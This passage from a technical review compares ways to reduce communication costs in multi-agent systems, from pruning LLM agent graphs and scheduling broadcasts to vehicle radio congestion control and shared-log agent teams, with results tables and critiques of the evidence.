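They tested the method on six benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with agents running Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. These are the results for graphs from G-Designer:

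| Links removed | Agents removed | Tokens saved | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 89.63% |
| 25% | None | 1.7% | 90.05% |
| 50% | None | 2.2% | 89.77% |
| 75% | None | 5.3% | 90.13% |
| 25% | 20% | 25.1% | 90.71% |
| 50% | 20% | 23.3% | 89.01% |
| 25% | 40% | 42.6% | 88.71% |

Removing links alone saved little, because every agent still read its own prompt and wrote its own reasoning. Most of the 25.1% saving came from removing agents, but removing 40% of them lowered accuracy on the programming benchmark by 6.5 points. The researchers suggest that in programming the roles complement one another, as when one agent writes the code and another checks it.

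The rise from 89.63% to 90.71% is weak evidence that pruning improves answers. The gains on the programming and general-knowledge benchmarks amount to about three and two questions, respectively. The researchers also chose this setting after comparing all six on the same benchmarks, which biases the results in its favour. The evidence that pruning reduces token use is stronger. With the same setting, graphs from three other programs used 20.1 to 25.6% fewer tokens. Token use fell in all 24 combinations of program and benchmark, while accuracy fell in seven.

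Blocking one link at a time can also undervalue links that back each other up. If two agents send a third the same essential fact, blocking only one message changes nothing, so both links may score zero and the method may remove both. Li and colleagues did not test groups of links, because the number of possible groups grows too fast. They measured the accuracy of the pruned teams, though, so losses from removing both links would have shown up in their results if they were common.

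However, these benchmarks are a weak test of whether links between agents are essential, because a single Qwen agent reasoning step by step already averaged 88.42% and the full team added only about one point.

### When fewer links use more tokens

Many programs that design these graphs treat the number of links as a measure of token use. In *Codebook Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that graphs with fewer links tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of about −0.4. They attribute this to agents writing longer answers when they receive less from others. On one set of mathematics problems, a chain used 2.9 times as many tokens as a complete graph.

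Their system chooses from a short list of graphs and predicts token use directly. For each benchmark, they ran 50 training problems through a complete graph, a chain, a star and three random graphs. The system stores the graphs that led to correct answers in a table called the codebook. For a new question, a small network proposes up to five graphs from the codebook, and another network predicts how likely each is to succeed and how many tokens it will use. Choosing takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 301 to 396 for programs that generate a graph step by step. The system used 21.9 to 33.2% fewer tokens than a step-by-step generator that ranks graphs by their number of links. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 84.6%, compared with 83.0% for the best earlier method, although each test ran only once.

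Yu and colleagues' codebook never filled more than six entries, even when it had room for 64. They conclude that only about six graphs are useful, but the training problems had run on only six graphs, so the codebook had little chance of including others. Their comparison with fixed graphs is more informative. The best fixed graph came within 1.4 percentage points of every generated one. The complete graph was best for the mathematics problems, a star for programming and a chain for general knowledge.

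Their main tests used three or four agents, and in teams that small the number of links is, unsurprisingly, a poor guide to cost. In a complete graph of four agents, each agent reads three messages, so removing three quarters of the links spares it about two. In a complete graph of 100, the same cut would spare each agent about 74.

### Short reports instead of negotiation

Robots that negotiate in a group discussion produce the same quadratic growth in traffic as any team in which every agent messages every other. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, replaced the discussion with a star. They simulated robot arms that share a workspace, each steered by a small language model. Each arm chooses its own action and reports it to a server in a fixed format, which states:

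- which objects and places the action needs for itself
- which other arms must act at the same moment
- which conditions must hold, such as another arm keeping a cabinet door open

The server applies fixed rules to find a set of actions that don't conflict, and tells the remaining arms to stop or wait. Each arm sends at most one report of fixed length per step, so total traffic grows in proportion to the number of arms. If a team grows from two arms to eight, traffic grows by a factor of 4, whereas quadratic growth would multiply it by 16.

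| Method | Message content per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-format reports | 43 bytes | 64.0% |
| Discussion (RoCo) | 3,147 bytes | 58.0% |
| Discussion (AutoGen) | 3,911 bytes | 70.0% |
| Central language model | 113 bytes | 66.7% |
| Conventional scheduling program | 84 bytes | 73.3% |

The two central methods also use a star, and their traffic also grew linearly. The linear growth therefore comes mainly from the topology, while the fixed format shortens each message. The conventional scheduler succeeded most often and needed only about twice as much data as the fixed-format method, so the reduction in data is large only relative to discussion. Packet headers would make that reduction smaller on a real network. If each method sent its data for an episode in ten packets with 28 bytes of headers each, discussion would use about 11 to 13 times as much data as the fixed-format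 method, instead of 73 to 90 times as much.

Fixed reports are also faster. With eight arms, Yang and colleagues measured less than 20 milliseconds per decision, compared with over 13 seconds for the slower discussion method. Going from one round of discussion to four raised AutoGen's success rate from 43.7% to 62.1%, but two more rounds added only 1.2 percentage points and increased traffic by almost half.

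The star's centre is less of a bottleneck here than in a team led by a language model, because a program that checks fields against rules has no context window to fill. But the format only works for conflicts that its designers foresaw, so an arm that detected a crack in a box would have no field for reporting it.

### When missing links prevent agreement

*AgentsNet* tests language-model agents on classic problems about networks. *AgentsNet* (2025) is also part of a larger test suite, MAFBench, which Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, used to compare topologies with 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents. Agents could exchange messages only with their direct neighbours. In the colouring task, each agent has to pick a colour that none of its neighbours has. In the consensus task, all agents must settle on the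 same value. The following results are for 100 agents:

| Topology | Colouring score | Consensus | Rounds for consensus | Tokens for consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world (mostly local links, a few shortcuts) | 98% | Failed | 15 | 10.7 million |
| Scale-free (a few agents with many links) | 97% | Failed | 11 | 5.7 million |
| Hierarchy | 98% | Failed | 15 | 8.3 million |
| Complete graph | Not tested | Reached | 3 | 2.6 million |

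Agents reached consensus consistently only on the complete graph. Colouring worked well with few links because each agent needs to know only its neighbours' choices. Extra links can make such tasks harder. In the matching task, where agents have to pair up, teams of 50 scored 24% on the complete graph, 68% on the scale-free graph and 80% on the hierarchy.

The complete graph also used the fewest tokens for consensus, although it has the most links. Every round calls all 100 models, and the sparse graphs ran for four to five times as many rounds. This result depends on short messages. In three rounds, a complete graph of 100 agents delivers 29,700 messages, so a total of 2.6 million tokens allows fewer than 90 per message. With 2,000-token reports, the messages alone would take about 59 million tokens.

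Orogat and colleagues attribute the failures to sparse graphs splitting into clusters that cannot merge within the available rounds. But they allowed up to 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of links on the shortest route between the two agents that are furthest apart, so a value had time to cross the whole graph and come back. A simple program could have reached consensus on any of these graphs by having every agent adopt and pass on the value of the lowest-numbered agent it had heard of. The models failed to relay or settle on a value even though the topology allowed it, so the result is better evidence about their behaviour than about how many links consensus needs.

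The test is also strict, since one dissenter among 100 agents makes the whole run a failure. The researchers ran each configuration only once. When the agents had to elect a single leader, only very small teams succeeded, even when every agent could talk to every other.

### Which teams can spare links

A team can lose links without much harm if its agents already have the same information, or if the task needs only messages between neighbours or a short merged summary. The remaining links can still deliver everything the task needs, but the agents also have to use those links well, which the models in the consensus test did not do.

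Cutting a link is risky when it is the only route for a private fact that the answer depends on. The risk is greatest when nobody can tell in advance which fact will matter, as in the lookup problem when the holder has to speak first. A graph pruned using earlier questions may lack a link needed to answer a new one.

Most evidence for pruning comes from small teams. Li and colleagues trained their method on five agents and also tried it on six. With six, it saved 10% of the tokens on general knowledge and 19% on programming without lowering accuracy. Yu and colleagues tested teams of up to ten agents. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed between 93.0% and 95.5% across these sizes, while accuracy on programming rose from 71.9% with two agents to 87.5% with ten. *AgentsNet* tests teams of up to 100 agents, but it compares ready-made topologies without pruning them.

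Scoring links by blocking them would also take far more computation in large teams. Li and colleagues' method runs the whole team ten times per link for each question. A graph with six links takes 60 runs per question, and a complete graph of 100 agents, with 9,900 links, would take 99,000. Designers of large teams would have to score groups of links together or start from a sparse graph based on what they know about the task.

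## Taking turns: who talks when

Scheduling means deciding which agents may send messages at each moment. It keeps every route open, unlike removing a link, so a private fact still arrives, but later.

Suppose 50 agents share a radio channel with room for five messages per time step, and each message reaches everyone. If the agents take turns in a fixed order, each one sends every tenth step. Its news is current in the step when it sends and then grows older until its next turn, nine steps later at most. At any moment, the latest news from a teammate is on average 4.5 steps old. In general, with n agents and K slots per step, the average age is (n/K − 1)/2 steps, so doubling the team roughly doubles it:

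| Agents | Steps between turns | Average age | Greatest age | Average age if one message in ten fails to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 4.5 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 20 | 9.5 | 19 | 11.7 |
| 200 | 40 | 19.5 | 39 | 23.9 |

The channel carries five messages per step in every row, so the traffic never exceeds its capacity, but agents in larger teams have older information about each other. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and the agents are drones flying at 5 metres a second, then in a team of 50 a teammate has moved an average of 2.25 metres since its last report. In a team of 100, the average is 4.75 metres.

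### Sharing a channel without a timetable

Contention occurs when several agents try to use the channel at the same moment. If two transmissions on one frequency overlap, a receiver in range of both may be unable to read either. Fixed time slots prevent this, but the agents need synchronised clocks and a list of team members. An agent with nothing to report also wastes its slot.

Sending at random needs no list, but it works much worse. With 50 agents, the best option is for each to send in any given slot with a probability of 1 in 50. Exactly one agent then sends in about 37% of the slots, and the rest stay empty or contain a collision. The gaps between an agent's successful messages also become irregular. Together, these effects raise the average age from 4.5 steps to about 26.

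Wi-Fi reduces collisions by having each device listen before it sends. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each sender sets a backoff timer, which runs only while the channel is silent. The sender whose timer runs out first transmits, and the others pause their timers until it has finished. Two timers can still run out at the same time, which becomes more likely as more agents compete.

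### Letting the most useful observation go first

In a fixed order, a drone that sees nothing gets as many turns as one that has found a survivor. Kim and colleagues built SchedNet, an early system in which agents learn who should send. At each step, at most K of the n agents may broadcast, and their messages together may not exceed a set number of bits. Each agent has three small neural networks:

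- The encoder turns the agent's observation into a short message.
- The weight generator turns the observation into a number, the weight, which estimates how much the observation matters to the team.
- The action selector chooses an action from the agent's own observation and the messages it receives.

Top(K) lets the K agents with the highest weights send. Softmax(K) picks the senders at random, with each agent's odds proportional to e^w, where w is its weight.

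Like Gated-ACML in the previous section, SchedNet uses a critic during training. Picking the highest weights is an all-or-nothing step, so the usual training method cannot trace an error back through it. SchedNet therefore trains the weight generators separately, adjusting each weight to raise the critic's prediction of the team's reward. After training, the agents need no central scheduler, because each can set its backoff timer to 1 minus its weight, so the agent with the highest weight sends first. In a simulated radio network, this let the right agents send 98% of the time and preserved 98.9% of the performance of perfect scheduling.

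The main experiments allowed one sender per step. In the first task, four predators searched a grid for a moving prey until all of them could see it. One predator saw an area of 5 × 5 squares and the others 3 × 3. SchedNet with Top(1) did 43% better than taking turns, measured by the time to finish. In a sample of 25 steps, the predator with the wide view sent 14 times and the others three or four times each. In the second task, two agents each had to reach a destination, but each could observe only the other's situation. SchedNet did 32% better than taking turns.

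Softmax(1) was only slightly better than taking turns in the first task, perhaps because it favored the predator with the wide view only a little. That predator's average weight was 0.74, compared with about 0.26 for each of the others, which gives it a 35% chance of sending. It would send 25% of the time in a fixed rotation and every time under Top(1).

Even with Top(1), the predators took twice as long as a team where everyone could send at every step. They took 3.4 times as long when the researchers replaced SchedNet's encoder with one trained in advance to preserve as much of the observation as possible. Choosing the right sender therefore helps much more if the message contains what the receivers need.

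Agents also have to learn to deal with old messages. Kim and colleagues made agents take turns after they had been trained with an earlier method, DIAL, in which every agent could send. These agents kept using the last message from each silent teammate, and did worse than agents trained with SchedNet because the outdated messages misled them.

Under Top(K), an agent whose weight is always low may never send, whereas a fixed rotation guarantees that every agent sends eventually. This weakness matters in large teams, but these tests could not reveal it because they used only two to four agents. An agent's weight also depends only on what it currently observes, so a drone hovering over a survivor could take turn after turn to repeat the same information.

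### Sending only when the news has changed

Event-triggered agents avoid such repetition by sending a message only when their information differs enough from what their teammates already have. *Event-Triggered Communication Network with Limited-Bandwidth Constraint for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents a version called ETCNet. Each agent remembers the last message it sent, and its teammates keep using that message until a new one arrives. A learned gate compares the old message with the one the agent would send now, whereas the gates in Gated-ACML consider only the current observation.

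The gate responds to more than the size of the change. In one task, two agents headed for destinations that moved, and each could see only the other's destination. In a recorded run, one agent stayed silent when its teammate's destination moved, because the old message still pointed the teammate in the right direction. The agent sent a new message later, when the old one would have misdirected the teammate.

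The researchers set every limited method to send in about half of all steps:

| Method | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Full communication | 16.2 |
| ETCNet | 16.5 |
| Gated-ACML | 33.8 |
| Random sending | 35.1 |
| SchedNet | 39.5 |

ETCNet's advantage comes largely from the receivers' memory. In SchedNet and Gated-ACML, agents treat a silent teammate as having sent a blank message. When Hu and colleagues removed the memory from ETCNet's receivers, the agents drifted towards sending all the time. In a chase with two to four predators, ETCNet and SchedNet performed about equally well, and nearly as well as full communication.

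Hu and colleagues use the channel's capacity to calculate how often each agent may send. Because every agent sends a separate copy to each teammate, the permitted share of steps is inversely proportional to n × (n − 1), where n is the number of agents. A channel that lets two agents each send in half of all steps would let ten agents each send in about 1% of them. The calculation mixes units, using base-2 logarithms for the channel and natural logarithms for the messages. With base 2 throughout, the limit in the first task would have been about 35% instead of 50%. This does not affect the comparison between methods, since all of them had the same target.

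A limit on average traffic does not prevent bursts. Suppose each of 50 agents sends a message in 8% of steps, on a channel that can carry five messages per step. The average is four messages per step, but even if the agents send independently, more than five try to send in about one step out of five. In practice, agents often react to the same event. If the agents are drones and a gust of wind pushes all 50 off course, they all have new information to send at once, and the channel needs ten steps to deliver it. The drones then have to take turns when fresh information matters most.

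Silence also becomes ambiguous when messages can get lost. If an update fails to arrive, the sender assumes its teammates have it, while they assume nothing has changed. Repeating the update occasionally limits how long the mistake can last.

### Cars on a crowded road

Cars with safety radios broadcast their position, speed and heading so that others can avoid hitting them. An accident can bring many of them into range of one another within seconds. ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, sets out the European rules for this situation in the specification *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Decentralized Congestion Control Mechanisms* (2018). Each car measures the channel load, which is the share of time the channel is busy, and limits its own sending by one of two methods.

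The reactive method uses a table. These are the suggested limits for messages that each take up to a millisecond to send:

| Channel load | Messages per car per second |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 10 |
| 30–39% | 5 |
| 40–49% | 2.5 |
| 50–60% | 2 |
| Above 60% | 1 |

The specification also allows cars to lower their transmission power so that fewer distant cars receive the signal, or send data faster so that each message takes less time. One weakness of the table is that neighbouring cars measure similar loads and change their rates together, which can make the load swing up and down.

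Under the adaptive method, each car updates its permitted share of airtime every 200 milliseconds:

new share = 0.984 × old share + 0.0012 × (0.68 − channel load)

Limits on the size of each change and on the share itself also apply. Amador, Soto and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of the ETSI DCC Adaptive Approach and Related Algorithms*, give a formula for the load at which such a system settles. With 400-byte messages on a 6-megabit channel, and leaving out radio overhead, it implies these rates:

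| Cars in range | Channel load | Messages allowed per car per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 11.3 |
| 200 | 64% | 6.0 |
| 400 | 66% | 3.1 |
| 800 | 67% | 1.6 |

Doubling the number of cars nearly halves each car's transmission rate, much as it would with fixed time slots. The channel stays usable, but the information the cars receive is older.

The total load adjusts faster than its division among the cars. When a car with a large share drives into a traffic jam, each update multiplies every car's share by 0.984 and then adds the same adjustment to all of them. The difference between its share and the others' therefore takes about 43 updates, or 8.6 seconds, to halve. In simulations by Amador and colleagues, the standard method worked well in steady traffic, but a variant that adapts faster did better after sudden changes.

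European cars also use event triggers. A car generates one to ten routine messages a second, and more when its speed or direction is changing. Hazard-warning services generate messages without waiting for the congestion controller, and these messages go to the front of the car's queue. Otherwise, the rules aim for equal shares. *Demand- and Priority-Aware Adaptive Congestion Control for Heterogeneous V2X Service Requirements* (Sepulcre, Tortosa-Garcia and Gozalvez, 2026) proposes taking into account how much each service needs to send and how urgently.

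The newer US standard, SAE J3161/1, counts cars instead of measuring the load. Fouda, Berry and Vukovic (2023), in *Study of BSM Inter-Packet Gap Tails in C-V2X Networks*, simulated it with these settings:

- With up to 25 other cars within 100 metres, a car sends every 100 milliseconds.
- Above that, the interval grows in proportion to the count, so it is 200 milliseconds with 50 cars.
- From 150 cars, the interval stays at 600 milliseconds.

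A group of 25 to 150 cars sends about 250 messages a second in total, whatever its size within that range. Above 150 cars, the total grows again, and 300 cars would send 500 messages a second.

An earlier US standard, SAE J2945/1, also lowered transmission power in dense traffic. Shah, Zaman and colleagues (2023) found in simulations, reported in *Scalable Cellular V2X Solutions*, that controlling the rate alone worked about as well, and lower power shortens the range. But Lee and Kim point out in *Rethinking Transmit Power Control for SAE J3161/1 Congestion Control Algorithm* that when only the rate can be adjusted, congestion quickly lengthens the gaps between received messages, and cars may track one another less accurately.

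### How sending less can keep information fresher

Shah and colleagues simulated a six-lane highway with 83 cars per 100 metres. Without congestion control, as few as 60% of messages reached cars 200 metres away. Congestion control raised reception within 200 metres by up to 50% and reduced the age of the information. With 13 cars per 100 metres, it made little difference. The dense case is a stress test, because each lane has a car every 7 metres, travelling at 108 kilometres an hour.

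Sending less often can make information fresher because fewer messages collide. If a car sends a message every 100 milliseconds but only one in five arrives, receivers get one every 500 milliseconds on average. If it sends every 300 milliseconds and nine in ten arrive, they get one every 333 milliseconds. But if three in five had arrived at the higher rate, the average gap would have been 167 milliseconds, and slowing to one message every 300 milliseconds would have lengthened it.

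Agents can also lose contact for long periods even when average reception is good. Under the cellular standard that Fouda and colleagues studied, a car listens for a second, rules out the slots that others are using, and picks one at random from the quietest fifth. It keeps this slot for 5 to 15 messages and then, with the simulated settings, has an 80% chance of keeping it for another such period. A car stays in one slot for about five seconds on average. If two cars choose the same slot, they transmit simultaneously every time and cannot hear each other. In the simulations, the longest gaps became much shorter when each car used a different slot once every few messages, though average reception fell slightly.

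Message age is the time since the sender generated the newest message the receiver has. AlSaqabi (2026), in *Age of Information Under DCC Rate Constraints for V2I Broadcast*, calculated it for roadside units that broadcast traffic-light timings and warnings, using counts of 762,050 vehicles at four junctions in Kuwait City. Under the European load limits, age varied more than fourfold over a day, from about 0.5 to 2 milliseconds. Real ages would be much higher. The model lets a unit send about 2,000 times a second on a quiet road, but the European limit cited by Amador and colleagues is one message every 25 milliseconds.

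In AlSaqabi's model, the age of information is inversely proportional to the difference between the target load and the current load. With a target of 50%, a rise in load from 30% to 40% doubles the age, and a further rise to 45% doubles it again. When a channel is near the target load, a few more cars can therefore make its information stale.

None of these simulations counted crashes, but a simple calculation shows how the age of a message affects safety. A car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 18 metres in 600 milliseconds. A receiver can largely correct for this, because the last message included the car's speed and direction. But if the car starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared just after sending, the predicted position is wrong by 3 centimetres after 100 milliseconds and by 1.1 metres after 600. The error grows with the square of the message's age.

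### Language-model agents that can leave the conversation

For teams of language models, scheduling saves tokens instead of airtime. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, trained a scheduler called ACTS for this purpose. In each round, every agent chooses one of six actions:

- broadcast its answer to all teammates
- send it only to selected teammates
- receive from all teammates
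- receive only from selected teammates
- work alone, which means writing one independent answer and then leaving the conversation
- stop, which means leaving without calling the language model again

An agent that leaves cannot return. In a team of three, the run ends early once two have left, and a final model then reads all the answers and decides.

A small network makes these choices based on the agents' roles and what has happened so far. It is trained with a reward for a correct final answer minus a penalty for tokens used, while the language models stay unchanged. The network scores each teammate's relevance and selects those with above-average scores. With two candidates, this normally selects one. With only one candidate, it selects nobody, because a single score cannot exceed its own average. Each score is calculated from both agents' internal states, so agents on separate machines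 would have to exchange data before deciding whether to talk.

Across nine benchmarks, teams of three GPT-OSS-120B agents averaged 75.0% with ACTS and 71.8% with the best rival scheduler, Agent Q-Mix, while a single agent averaged 57.8%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 69.4%, 63.2% and 56.8%. ACTS used 15.4% fewer tokens than Agent Q-Mix with the first model and 13.8% fewer with the second. The benefit depended heavily on the task, as these results for GPT-OSS-120B show:

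| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: tokens per question | Humanity's Last Exam: accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam: tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.0% | 5,800 | 42.4% | 4,500 |
| Debate | 21.4% | 14,100 | 42.8% | 12,300 |
| Agent Q-Mix | 40.0% | 8,700 | 38.4% | 7,900 |
| ACTS | 46.7% | 7,100 | 43.2% | 6,400 |

HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several documents, and ACTS more than doubled the single agent's score while using 22% more tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it used 42% more tokens than a single agent and gained the equivalent of two questions out of 250. The scheduler partly learned this difference. With DeepSeek agents, "stop" made up 4% of the actions on HotpotQA and 21% on Humanity's Last Exam.

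The results do not show how much of the gain comes from communication. All three agents receive the same question and documents, and Li and colleagues did not compare ACTS with a vote among independent answers that used as many tokens, the comparison that mattered in *PACE*. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. One test of ACTS's components is also hard to interpret, because replacing the part that assigns credit to agents during training gave the same average accuracy as Agent Q-Mix on both models, to two decimal places, although the token counts differed.

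It is also unclear whether such a scheduler could manage fifty agents, because the teams had only three. Runs lasted at most two or three rounds, so old information had little time to cause problems. In a longer project, a teammate might disprove the answer of an agent that had permanently withdrawn. That agent could not correct its answer, and the final model would still read the wrong one.

### When old news is good enough

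The acceptable age of a message depends on how fast its subject changes. If a task can tolerate news that is at most A steps old, a fixed rotation with K slots per step can serve

n ≤ K × (A + 1)

agents. Drones that fly half a metre per step and need to know one another's positions to within 2 metres can tolerate an age of four steps, so five slots are enough for 25 of them. If 10 metres is close enough, the limit rises to 105. For a report about something that doesn't move, such as a wall or an empty square in a search for a stationary target, age imposes almost no limit.

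Prediction extends these limits while agents move steadily, as with the cars, and event triggers help when changes are rare. Neither works well when many agents change course at once.

Outdated information causes the most trouble when agents must make different choices at the same time. Suppose two of the 50 drones decide to search the same square. Each may have to wait nine steps to announce its choice, and by then both could be on their way. They can avoid this by announcing a choice and waiting a full rotation of ten steps before acting on it. Unless a message is lost, any competing claim will have arrived by then, and a rule agreed in advance can settle the conflict. In a team of 100, the wait is 20 steps.

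A wait of 20 steps hardly matters if searching a square takes 500 steps, but it is too long for two drones that will collide in five. The team can reserve one of its five slots for urgent messages and use the other four for the rotation. In a team of 50, this raises the average age of routine news from 4.5 to 5.75 steps, but a single urgent message can go out in the next step. If ten drones have urgent news at once, the last of them still waits ten steps.

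## Coordinating through shared files and observation

Agents can share information without sending each other messages. A program can write its findings to a file that teammates read when they need to, and a robot can watch where its neighbours are going. Both practices contradict premise 1, that coordination requires messages, if a message means something one agent sends to another. The narrower version of the premise still holds, because private facts must reach the agents that need them. But a shared file can greatly reduce how much each agent has to read.

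### Writing once and reading selectively

Suppose each agent writes one 200-token finding and needs the findings of five teammates. Leaving out search queries, these are the tokens each agent reads:

| How an agent uses the file | Team of 100 | Team of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every finding | 19,800 | 199,800 |
| Reads a ten-token headline for each finding, then five findings in full | 1,990 | 10,990 |
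| Searches for the five findings and reads only those | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An agent that reads the whole shared file has as much to read as it would in a group chat. Reading only headlines removes most of that work, but every new agent still adds a headline for everyone else to read. The amount each agent reads is independent of team size only when agents search the file.

Addressed messages could save as much as a shared file if every sender knew which teammates needed its finding. The writer of a file doesn't need to know this or stop work to answer questions, and the finding is still available to an agent that needs it a day later. In the lookup problem, the reader names the entry it wants and gets it from the file. However, an agent won't search for a fault it has no reason to suspect.

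Shared files also create conflicts. If two agents copy a file, edit their copies and save them, the later save can erase the earlier one. Suppose each agent picks one of 50 files at random to edit. Five agents form 10 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 50 chance of picking the same file, so there are 0.2 clashes on average. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and average 3.8 clashes. A lock, which lets only one agent edit a file at a time, prevents lost work but makes the agents take turns. If each agent needs the file for 30 seconds in every ten minutes, at most 20 agents can share it.

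Agents also have to use the file well, and in *Silo-Bench* the strongest model did worse with shared files than with either kind of message.

### Identical agents with a shared log

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared small teams that share a workspace with the same number of agents working alone. All the agents run the same model with the same instructions, and none of them leads. Each has its own context window and a private directory. The rest of the workspace is common to all and includes:

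- a log to which agents can add findings but not change earlier entries
- numbered slots, one for each agent
- a score board that lists the measured result of each attempt

An agent claims a numbered slot by creating a directory with the same number, and the operating system lets only one agent succeed. The agent then writes down its approach, reads the others' and changes its plan if an agent in a lower-numbered slot has already chosen the same approach. It should adopt a teammate's approach only if the measured result is clearly better, its own approach is blocked or the run is ending, and even then it should keep one real difference. Agents also have instructions to check shared files before and after changing them, and an empty file in which to write their own rules for avoiding collisions.

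The researchers tested these teams on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal and clear between six and ten levels. The agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a game counted as solved if any agent cleared every level:

| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved by independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Games solved by a communicating team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
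| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

These are averages over 25 games, and teams of five solved only four of them even once. About a third of their score comes from one game, which they solved 65% of the time and 64 agents working alone never solved. By the paper's figures, a pool of 33 independent agents with the same average would never solve that game either, but would solve two of the others about half the time, compared with 15% and 20% for the teams. Five communicating agents therefore match 33 independent ones on average, but can't replace them on every game.

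The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But the pools of 13 and 33 independent agents needed 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams they matched. Communication was a burden at first, and independent agents were ahead until each had used about 400,000 output tokens. In a separate test on two games, five agents sharing one agent's allowance of moves did worse than a single agent with that allowance.

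Two features of the ARC-AGI-3 test helped the teams. Reading and writing notes used up no moves. The software also periodically paused agents that got ahead until slower teammates caught up, and the paused agents could read the log. Independent agents were not paused, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the log and the pauses.

### Better packing and smaller programs

The next task was to write a program that packs between 100 and 10,000 irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The score was the average share of the rectangle that the pieces filled. The best of 20 three-agent teams reached 94.5% in three hours. The best of 60 single agents, with the same total working time as the teams, reached 88.3%, and the best earlier result was 89.4%. In runs of up to 72 hours, the better of two four-agent teams reached 92.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 91.0% with Sonnet 4.6,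 while the best of 12 single agents reached 89.3% and 89.1%, respectively. Because the researchers compared the best runs, these figures don't measure how well a typical team does.

In the record run, a short log entry was enough for one agent to build on another's idea. One agent proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow to benefit. A teammate rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. Another agent then extended the rule to count contact with the walls.

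In the last of these tasks, agents had 96 hours to build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got the compressed program down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160, and the best known human solution takes 2,461. The team was behind for about the first hour. Near the end, one agent had a version of 1,993 bytes, larger than the team's best of 1,970. The agent combined it with a teammate's design and took the lead. There was only one team, so the size of its advantage may be partly due to luck.

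### Why a reliable score matters

Sharing did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. A single Sonnet agent solved 52.5% of them and a team of two solved 60.7%, but at least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%. The difference between the two pairs is only one or two tasks, measured over a handful of trials. The comparison also favours the independent pair, which submitted two solutions per task while the team submitted one.

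Park and colleagues suggest that the agents lacked a reliable way to measure progress. The checks they could run often covered only part of a task. For example, the available check for a mailing list tested whether people could subscribe, while the final grader also tested announcements and unsubscribing.

Suppose a task has two steps. Agent A needs one hour for the first step and five for the second, while agent B needs four hours for the first and two for the second. Working alone, each takes six hours. If a score confirms A's first step after an hour, B can build on it and finish two hours later, so the team takes three hours.

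In the general version, a task has m steps, and each agent finds the next step after a random time that averages 1/λ. A team of k agents that moves on together after each success takes, on average,

m / (k × λ)

If each of ten steps takes one agent an hour on average, five agents that share their progress finish in about two hours on average. Within five hours, they are almost certain to finish, while the chance that at least one of five independent agents finishes is only 15%. Communication gains nothing on a task with just one step, because both groups finish when their fastest agent does. It also gains little on a long task without reliable intermediate scores, because no agent can tell which partial result to build on.

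A misleading score can make a team perform worse, because the log spreads mistakes as easily as discoveries. Copying also slows the team when it leads agents to search in the same places. If the five agents in the example behave like two independent searchers, the ten steps take five hours instead of two.

The formula implies that doubling the team always halves the time, but it leaves out the time agents spend reading. These experiments used teams of at most five agents, so they barely tested the effect of reading time. If each agent wrote a 200-token entry every ten minutes, five agents would add 6,000 tokens an hour to the log. A thousand agents would add 1.2 million, more than GPT-6 Astra's context window.

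### Larger shared workspaces

Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. 冷眸's Chinese-language summary, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), reports that with the company's Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while independent agents found 21 using about 6.5 million. But about half of the group's findings were outside the directories that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so the forum's clear benefit was in helping agents decide where to look.

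Tasks that depended on one another were harder to share. Adding agents did not automatically make this work more efficient, and groups could avoid conflicts by dividing it so completely that members became isolated. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they use one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs. They struggle more when they work with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

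Formal mathematics suits a shared workspace because a computer can check each step of a proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had already written the first complete formal proof, published in September. The larger run is therefore evidence that 1,000 agents can work from one database, but not that the task needed so many.

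### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. They proved that a fluid starting at rest and driven only by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to put it into a form a computer could check.

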